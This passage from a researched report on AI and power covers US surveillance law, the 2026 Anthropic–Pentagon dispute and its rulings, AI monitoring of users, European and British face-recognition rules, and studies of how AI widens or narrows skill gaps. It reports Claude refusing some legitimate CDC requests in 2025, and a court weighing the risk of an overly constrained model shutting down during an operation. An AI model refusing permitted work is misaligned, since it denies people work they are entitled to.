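Plate readers fall between the two. In a lawsuit over 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, the plaintiffs showed that the network had logged one man's car 526 times in about four and a half months. But a federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026 because the cameras did not yet capture enough of people's movements. On that reasoning, a city could cross the constitutional line just by adding cameras, and nobody could say in advance how many it would take. Bondank (2026) warns in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI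 Surveillance* that a system sold to read plates can now track dissenters.

Purchased data is a bigger gap. A weather app might send a phone's location to an advertising company, which sells it to a broker, which sells it to a government agency. Officials argue that the agency needs no warrant because it has not forced anyone to hand over the data.

Contractors then combine such data with government files. Epstein cites reporting that ELITE, a Palantir app for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score for their address. He also says these companies' software can flag criticism of the administration as suspicious. He is a campaigner, and it is unclear how often officials use the software that way.

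Congress could require a warrant for purchased data. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

This gap in the law was central to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

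US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. It also said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons.

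The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Its spokesman added that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). The two sides were partly addressing different concerns. If buying location records in bulk is lawful, a promise to act lawfully permits much of what Anthropic feared.

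Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide its services. Amodei noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He formally applied the label in March, under two laws.

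Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed the company to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

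On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation. The court was applying a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. In the majority's view, that risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes that line and the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

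The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider punishments. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

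### Companies as a check, and as a power

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can resist a government at great cost to itself. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that other companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

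The refusal was a weak check on surveillance, though, because Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model the department had already installed. If officials had broken those limits, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

The department could also find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within days. OpenAI had the agreement amended after criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the new terms rule out domestic surveillance, including with purchased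 personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Anthropic's stand may therefore have led a competitor to secure some protection for Americans.

Those terms also have gaps. They forbid "deliberate" tracking and bar officials from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what this means for Americans whose records turn up incidentally in a large dataset. For example, an analyst who searches location data from a million phones near a port for foreign smugglers also obtains the dockworkers' movements, without having set out to track them.

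Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. He was right that nobody elected Amodei, although his response was unlawful in several respects. Anthropic also decided on its own to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. Voters might well approve, but they had no say in the decision. A company's safeguards can also obstruct public work by accident. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

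A company's refusal matters more when there are fewer suppliers. If ten companies sell equally good models, one company's refusal protects nobody from surveillance unless the other nine refuse too. If only one company sells a model that good, its refusal could stop a surveillance programme, but its executives could also stop programmes that voters want. A law on purchased data would avoid this trade-off by binding every agency, whichever model it used. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, responded to the dispute by calling for binding rules on AI in national security.

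### Developers who watch their users

AI developers also monitor their users. A typical system uses a classifier to score each conversation and may block a reply if the score is high. Staff may then read the conversation and suspend the account, and in rare cases they tell the police. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has automated safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. The version for national security agencies only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, so Anthropic can monitor an ordinary customer more closely than it can monitor the US military.

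There are good reasons to monitor AI users. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That June, its systems had flagged a Canadian user's messages about gun violence. Staff closed the account and discussed calling the police, but decided that the messages did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then loosened its criteria for reporting.

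A lower threshold for reporting users to the police will also flag more people who pose no danger, such as novelists and angry teenagers. If a company with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them each year, police would receive 5,000 mistaken reports. The people reported might never learn why an officer had come to the door. Users who expect this may stop asking about things they have every right to discuss, including their own violent thoughts.

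The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a company that reads its users' messages on its own initiative needs no warrant, and police can generally use what it passes on. If officials direct the scanning, the company may count as their agent and the amendment may apply. The developer also writes the rules, judges whether a user broke them, and often hears the appeal. Pettit would call that domination if losing the account were serious enough. At present a suspended user can usually sign up with a competitor, which is better protection than the appeal. That protection would be much weaker if developers shared lists of banned users, or if one model became so much better than the rest that people could not do their jobs without it.

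### Bans in Europe and guidance in Britain

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of monitoring since 2 February 2025. Under its ban on social scoring, governments and companies may not rate people over time on their behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour. A lender can still consider whether an applicant repaid earlier loans. A score like the one in Tirole's model, which made a good reputation depend on political loyalty, would almost certainly be illegal.

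The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

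National law must also permit the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

The Act does not cover systems used solely for national security or defence. It also allows police to search recorded footage, which would let them identify everyone who attended a march the day before. Many of these searches will need authorisation, but that requirement is part of the rules for "high-risk" systems. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

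In 2025 Hungary's government banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition, which exposed the weakness of the distinction between live and later use. Lawyers disagreed about whether comparing photographs shortly after they were taken counted as live use. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the EU's AI Act.

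British police began using live face recognition without a law written for it, relying on their general powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. National guidance followed in 2022. Forces now publish their policies and immediately delete the face data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist.

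Recent British deployments of facial recognition have produced very few false alerts, so whom the police choose to look for matters more than the software's accuracy. A senior police officer normally authorises each deployment, whereas the EU's AI Act requires authorisation from someone outside the police. The Metropolitan Police has defeated a High Court challenge to its facial recognition policy. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for the technology.

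### Whether the restraints work

Local bans often fail when police can borrow a system from someone else. San Francisco banned police face recognition in 2019 and Austin in 2020, but The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them at least five times in San Francisco and 13 times in Austin. With so few requests, the bans probably still reduced use a great deal. The failure was worse in New Orleans, where the rules restricted face recognition to searches for suspects in violent crimes, but officers received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for about two years. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before the Post revealed them.

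The British ruling changed how police use live facial recognition but did not reduce its use. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology, and the Metropolitan Police now scans millions of faces a year. This result is reasonable if the main problem was arbitrary watchlists, but poor if it was the scanning itself.

Requiring warrants does not always keep the number of searches low. American police, for example, used "geofence" warrants to make Google list the phones that had been near a crime scene. Google received about 1,000 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Each needed a judge's approval, but one approval could cover everyone in the area. Google did more than the judges to end the practice when it later moved people's location histories from its servers to their phones, which left it with nothing to search.

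The effect of an audit can wear off. In 2023 an inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data. ICE said it had stopped using such data, but in 2025 it bought access to a new tool for tracking phones.

The FBI has cut back its searches for Americans' information in a database of messages that American intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad. Many of the messages are to or from Americans. The bureau made almost three million such searches in the year to November 2021, about 119,000 the year after and about 5,500 in 2024. One hacking investigation accounted for some 1.9 million of the earlier searches, so the first drop overstates the change. But the FBI had also changed its software so that agents no longer searched this database by default, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.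 It had a strong incentive to improve because Congress had to decide whether to renew the law that allowed the collection.

A default setting applies to every search, including searches by officers who have never read the policy. A similar change to Flock's network might require a case number and a second officer's approval for every search outside the force's own area. Under that rule, the Sedgwick chief could still have invented a case number, but he would have needed a colleague to approve each search.

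### Watching the officials

Citizens can monitor some of these systems and the people who run them. Volunteers have mapped tens of thousands of license plate readers on the website DeFlock. Another site, Have I Been Flocked, collects search logs that police release under public records laws, so drivers can check whether anyone has looked up their plates. Wisconsin prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer with misconduct in 2026 after a driver found the officer's searches on the site.

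People's own records can also clear them. A Colorado officer accused a woman of stealing a parcel because plate readers had recorded her truck nearby. R Street quotes him telling her that not even "a breath of fresh air" could enter or leave the town without the police knowing. She gathered footage from the truck's cameras, and the police dropped the case.

AI lets people without much money take on larger monitoring projects. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that checked the expense claims of members of Congress and flagged thousands as suspicious. One member had claimed for 13 meals in a day. In 2021, the Belgian artist Dries Depoorter wrote software that scanned the Flemish parliament's live video, identified politicians who were looking at their phones and posted clips of them online.

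These projects rarely threaten the balance of power between citizens and the state, because a volunteer who catches an official still needs a prosecutor, an employer or the voters to impose a penalty. Officials can also hide in ways that most citizens can't. When American immigration agents began wearing masks on duty, activists used AI to guess what their full faces looked like and searched for matches. This method can hurt innocent people. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people circulated AI-generated pictures of the agent without his mask and blamed an uninvolved man.

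Citizens' tools depend on suppliers as well. ICEBlock, an iPhone app, let people report where they had seen immigration agents. The US attorney general said such apps endangered the agents, while ICEBlock's developer said it was no different from warning drivers about speed traps. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked Apple to remove the app from its store, and Apple did so the same day, without a court order.

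## Whether AI narrows or widens gaps between its users

Apart from monitoring, a capability gap between AI users could concentrate power. AI narrows this gap, at least for a while, if it helps the weakest users most, but widens it if it helps the strongest most.

One chatbot can do both. Two shopkeepers use it for a tax return with 100 questions. The first could answer 85 of them unaided and the second only 40. The chatbot correctly answers 80% of the questions that each of them can't, so the first now gets 97 right and the second 88. The gap between them falls from 45 questions to 9:

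gap with the tool = gap without it × (1 − share of missing answers the tool supplies)

Then both ask how to raise their profits, and the chatbot gives them the same ten suggestions. Five would add $50 a month and five would lose $50. Each shopkeeper has time to try four. The first, who makes $400 a month, picks three good ideas and one bad one, and gains $100. The second, who makes $200, picks one good idea and three bad ones, and loses $100. The gap between them doubles, from $200 to $400:

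difference in gains = 2 × suggestions tried × value of each × difference in the share of good picks

A better chatbot shrinks the first gap because it supplies more of the missing answers. It could widen the second, because good judgement matters more when more depends on the chatbot's suggestions. But if the chatbot improves by making fewer bad suggestions, judgement matters less and the second gap could shrink too.

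### Support staff, writers and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions about business software by online chat. The company introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during each chat. Staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company gave the assistant to different people at different times, so the economists could compare those who already had it with those who did not yet have it.

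With the AI assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced staff improved by 30%, while the best staff gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' and no assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best workers' methods to the others, and weaker workers' messages came to resemble those of stronger ones. Some of this was real learning, since people who had used the assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it.

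Earlier experiments mostly found the same pattern. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, review several:

- Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks. They wrote faster and better, and the weakest writers gained most.
- Among 758 management consultants, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17% on tasks that suited the model.
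- Across three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

The best-known exception is a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own long-running projects. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that such people had probably already found efficient ways to work. Newer models have long since overtaken those used in all these experiments, so the exact percentages are out of date. The pattern may last longer, because even a much better tool can't help users by giving them answers they already have.

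Most of these experiments compared people who did the same job and whose employers had already screened them for ability. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range of people, so in late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave them a business problem. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

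Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree outscored those with less education by 0.55 standard deviations. AI narrowed the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.14. The better-educated group still wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better, which helps explain why some of the gap remained.

Everyone then answered further questions without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than people who hadn't, and the less educated users kept a small part of their gain. But a gap of 0.20 standard deviations between the education groups reappeared, so most of the narrowing depended on continued access to the assistant.

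### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

Running a small business leaves more to the owner's judgement. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from fast-food outlets to poultry farms. About half, chosen at random, got free use of an assistant built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The rest received business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenues and profits in four surveys.

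On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses started in the top half did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses started in the bottom half did about 8% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and makes a more cautious claim about the gain. The evidence for the loss is stronger, and the gain could be due to chance.

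Owners of strong and weak businesses asked the assistant similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess whether a business was strong or weak, and it did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's messages or the advice the owner received. The owners differed in which advice they followed. When owners of weak businesses described recent changes, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those who had it. A discount loses money if it attracts no extra customers. Owners of strong businesses made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or stocking a new car-wash detergent.

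Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners, like the first shopkeeper, were better at choosing among suggestions. That is the most likely explanation, but their analysis of the texts was exploratory and does not rule out a simpler one. Some weak owners may have recognised the better idea but been unable to afford it, because a backup power supply takes capital and cutting prices does not. The assistant also had only what owners typed to work with. A current model that could read a shop's accounts might calculate that a discount would lose money and advise against it.

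Evidence from outside Kenya also suggests that AI can widen gaps. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 programmers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, and a university debating competition in which AI helped the strongest debaters most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), however, found signs in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba that AI can disrupt how top performers work, which would narrow the gap by making them perform worse.

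Differences in skill with AI could also create gaps between people who are otherwise equally able. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at a Texas university spend three days teaching themselves about language models. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. ChatGPT raised exam scores on average. Skill at questioning the chatbot and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of that skill gained almost nothing or even did worse.

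Giving beginners a simple list of topics to study, in order, reduced the spread. If a page of guidance can do that, employers and schools could close part of this gap cheaply. The result calls for some caution because the students rated their own skill with AI in a survey. They were also using language models to study language models, so familiarity with chatbots may have helped more than it would in a subject like chemistry.

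### Directing AI agents

The user of an AI agent decides what it should do and whether the result is good enough, rather than writing the code or the memo. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

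Claude read each transcript and rated how well the person understood the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow. Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded. The strictest measure, "verified success", required hard evidence such as passing tests.

| | Novices at the task | More knowledgeable users |
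|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Agent's actions per instruction | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Occupation mattered even less. Software professionals reached verified success in 30% of sessions and everyone else in 26%. The agents therefore seem to narrow the gap between programmers and other people, while leaving a large gap between people who understand their problem and people who don't.

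Some of the second gap may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for reasons unrelated to expertise may still have made its user look less expert. The comparison accounts for the type, value and subject of the work, but expertise was not randomly assigned, so other differences between users may explain part of the gap.

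Experienced programmers seem to get good results from AI agents by supervising them closely. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept the most important parts of a program for themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73% of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and that 59% worked without an agent when that would be faster or easier.

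### What usage records can show

AI companies have far more data than any experimenter. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index drew on a sample of a million conversations (Anthropic, 2026). People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 10% more successful in their conversations than newer users. They also used Claude more for work and less for personal matters.

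The difference was about 5 percentage points before any adjustment. Comparing people who brought the same kind of task reduced it to about 3 points, and also adjusting for the model, country and purpose raised it to about 4. Experienced users therefore weren't just bringing easier tasks. But these adjustments can't show that the same person improves with practice, because early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

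People who quit are also missing from the data. In a group of 100 new users, half might succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful people quit within six months, the average among those who stayed would be about 63%, even if nobody had learned anything. That increase of about 3 points is close to the gap Anthropic found. The company acknowledges both problems and hopes to separate them with later data.

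In the Kenyan experiment, owners who had used ChatGPT before benefited no more from the assistant than those who hadn't, which is another reason for doubt. The March figures show a difference of a few points in how often a chatbot conversation succeeds, as judged by the chatbot. That can't support the claim in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* that the figures show a skills gap "hardening into a class gap in real time".

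OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) compares people within the same companies. VentureBeat reports that workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. Among people who had logged in during the past month, 19% had never tried the data analysis feature. Companies differed less than individuals in total messages. Companies at the 95th percentile sent about twice as many per employee as the median company, but seven times as many through custom tools built for particular jobs.

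The number of messages people send to a chatbot doesn't measure how much work they get done with it. A programmer who writes one precise instruction and gets working code sends fewer messages than a colleague who argues with the chatbot all afternoon. Email and spreadsheet use is probably just as uneven, and few people would call that a gap in power. Workers who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task did report saving five times as much time as those who used it for four. But they estimated their own savings, and people whose jobs suit AI would naturally both use it for more things and save more time.

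The heaviest users are also not necessarily the most powerful people in a company. Junior staff use AI more than executives do, according to *OpenAI 首次披露企业版后台数据*, a report on OpenAI's business data from August 2026 by the Chinese business site TMTPost.

Both companies sell the product whose benefits they are measuring, and each gains if customers fear falling behind. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because they can't read the transcripts.

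Evidence from later releases is mixed. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) matched about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who most often delegated whole tasks were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. Their optimism may be justified, or people who are already optimistic may delegate more.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines how businesses use the company's most capable, or "frontier", models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that business requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Technical departments used frontier models only slightly more than others. The share of messages that the average person in a research department sent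 to frontier models was 1.18 times that of the average business user.

The gap looks much larger when the comparison includes people who build AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked about tasks that AI does well. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task now took them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. At OpenAI, the median researcher used AI to generate more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The amount of text is no better a measure of finished work than the number of messages. Employees at both companies also have jobs that suit AI unusually well, so other workers might not match them even with the same tools and training.

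### Income, education and country

Many people do not use AI, and those who do tend to be better off. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) summarises new US Census Bureau surveys, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimates use around the world from data its software collects.

| Comparison | Group using AI more | Group using AI less |
|---|---|---|
| US household income | $150,000 or more: 77% | Under $25,000: 42% |
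| US education | Bachelor's degree: 75% | No high school diploma: 33% |
| US men and women | Men: 62% | Women: 53% |
| Working-age people worldwide, end of 2025 | Global North: 24.7% | Global South: 14.1% |

The American and worldwide figures come from different methods, so they aren't comparable. Microsoft's estimate for the United States, 28.3%, is lower than even the Census figure for people without a high school diploma.

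Well-paid people also report larger benefits. Among Americans who have used AI, 53% of those earning more than $150,000 say it makes them more productive, against 30% of those earning under $25,000. Part of this difference must come from the work itself, since lawyers write more than cleaners do. But Bailey also cites a survey of Claude users in which low-paid workers reported large gains, often because AI let them do things they couldn't do before.

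Some of these gaps are closing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, found that the gender gap was shrinking. Bailey mentions Google research in which a single training session tripled daily use among British women. In Anthropic's March data, the five US states with the highest use per person fell from 30% to 24% of the total in six months. At that rate, states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years.

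The gap between countries is growing. AI use in the Global North rose nearly twice as fast as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. The top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48% in Anthropic's data. Price is one obstacle that developers can remove. Microsoft credits the Chinese company DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot and an open-weight model, with rapid growth in Africa.

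### More output is not more power

These studies measure resolved chats, exam marks, profits, messages and successful conversations, and none measures political power. No participant used AI to win an election, change a law or make someone else obey, and hardly any of the experiments set participants against one another, as a lawsuit or a negotiation would.

A narrower gap between workers can increase someone else's power over them. When a new support worker can match a veteran after two months, the company can replace the veteran more easily, so the veteran has less bargaining power. The same reasoning applied earlier to a ruler's police officers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so nobody knows how the company and its staff shared the gain. People interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, according to Anthropic's *Working with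 AI* (2026).

Widespread use of AI doesn't guarantee ordinary people a say in government. Hereditary rulers govern the United Arab Emirates, which Microsoft ranks first in the world for AI use, with 64% of working-age people using it. The United States ranks 24th, although it leads in developing frontier models. A government's power may depend far more on its own access to AI than on how many of its citizens use a chatbot.

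The results still matter to the argument about power, because money and competence are useful in politics. If AI raises the profits of strong businesses and lowers those of weak ones, the strong businesses will have more to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. But the Kenyan owners mostly made less than $340 a month, and a 15% gain on that buys very little influence.

### Whether skill will matter less

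Some tools already require almost no skill with AI. The customer support assistant suggested replies without anyone having to write a prompt. Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, can save instructions for a complicated job as "skills" and share them, so a beginner can follow an expert's method. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of users work with skills. Companies have a strong incentive to make their products easier to use, since most potential customers are not experts.

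The opposing argument is that people are giving agents longer tasks, on which small differences in judgement can add up. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The table shows how often two people would complete a task that required every decision to be right, if one chose correctly 99% of the time and the other 95%.

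| Decisions left to the person | Right 99% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

This calculation exaggerates the danger, because people can often notice a mistake and go back. It also assumes that longer tasks leave more decisions to the user. If agents take over more of the planning, or ask a question whenever an instruction is unclear, a week-long job might need no more human decisions than an hour-long one does now. In Anthropic's coding data, success rates rose over seven months for both software professionals and everyone else, but the small gap between them stayed the same.

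AI may also change people's skills. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI affects both what people produce and how much skill they keep. Under some conditions, the population splits into separate groups, as some people become more skilled and others less. A more capable AI can then lower total productivity because it leaves more people in the less skilled group. The Argentine and customer support studies are mildly reassuring, since neither found that people did worse once the AI was gone, though Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did do worse.

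Skill at operating the software will probably matter less over time. Knowing a subject well enough to choose a sensible aim and recognise a bad result should stay valuable for longer, although in the coding data mastery seems to add little beyond competence.

Gaps between users could then depend more on how many agents each person can pay for and supervise. Bailey asks whether a small elite will command swarms of agents, or whether agents will give people with ideas but no capital a team they could not otherwise afford. Cost already matters, since only 9% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said prices and usage limits did not affect how they used agents.

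Supervising AI agents takes time as well as money. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A large company can hire people to do that reading, but a plumber who runs her own business can't spare the time.

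## What unequal access to AI does when people compete or bargain

A support worker who uses AI to resolve more problems doesn't stop a coworker from doing the same. But when people bargain over a price, every dollar the buyer saves is one the seller doesn't get. If a landlord and a tenant both get an AI assistant that helps them negotiate twice as well, the rent may not change, but if only the landlord gets one, the rent will probably go up.

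### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, divide the differences between people who use AI agents into three dimensions.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent. A company may not sell its agent in her country, she may not be able to afford one, or she may not find one that works well in her language. Some people could have an agent but don't want one. Others will happily accept a slightly worse decision to save effort, a trade-off that Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect to shape demand for agents.

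Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the outside systems it can use, and its disposition, such as how readily it compromises. Access to outside systems can matter as much as intelligence. An agent that can log in to an airline's booking system and claim a refund is more useful than a cleverer one that can only explain how.

Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Suppose a builder and a customer are in a lawsuit, and each searches thousands of old emails for one that would win the case. If each agent searches independently and has a 2% chance of finding such an email, then:

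chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it = 1 − 0.98^*n*

The customer, running five agents, has about a 10% chance, while the builder, running 100, has about an 87% chance. But copies of one model tend to look in the same places, so the builder's real advantage is smaller. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which returns fell steeply when agents were very alike, and several different weaker agents sometimes beat a single stronger one.

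They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because people can delegate to them instead of having to use them as tools. Even a better spreadsheet is limited by the hours its owner can spend using it, whereas a hundred agents can pursue a hundred disputes while she sleeps. Agents also interact with each other directly, so a negotiation between two people can become one between their software.

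Rich people and large companies have always delegated to lawyers, brokers and staff, but AI makes delegation cheaper and faster. Hiring a hundred lawyers takes months, and some of them will object to a dishonest case. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether society should tolerate unequal AI agents as it tolerates unequal access to lawyers, or be stricter because agents can work on such a large scale.

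### Project Deal

The most realistic test of agent quality so far had agents trade people's real belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025 for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person got a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

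The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this until the end, when they exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, which had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

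Because the models were assigned at random, differences in outcome are probably due to the models. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
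| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

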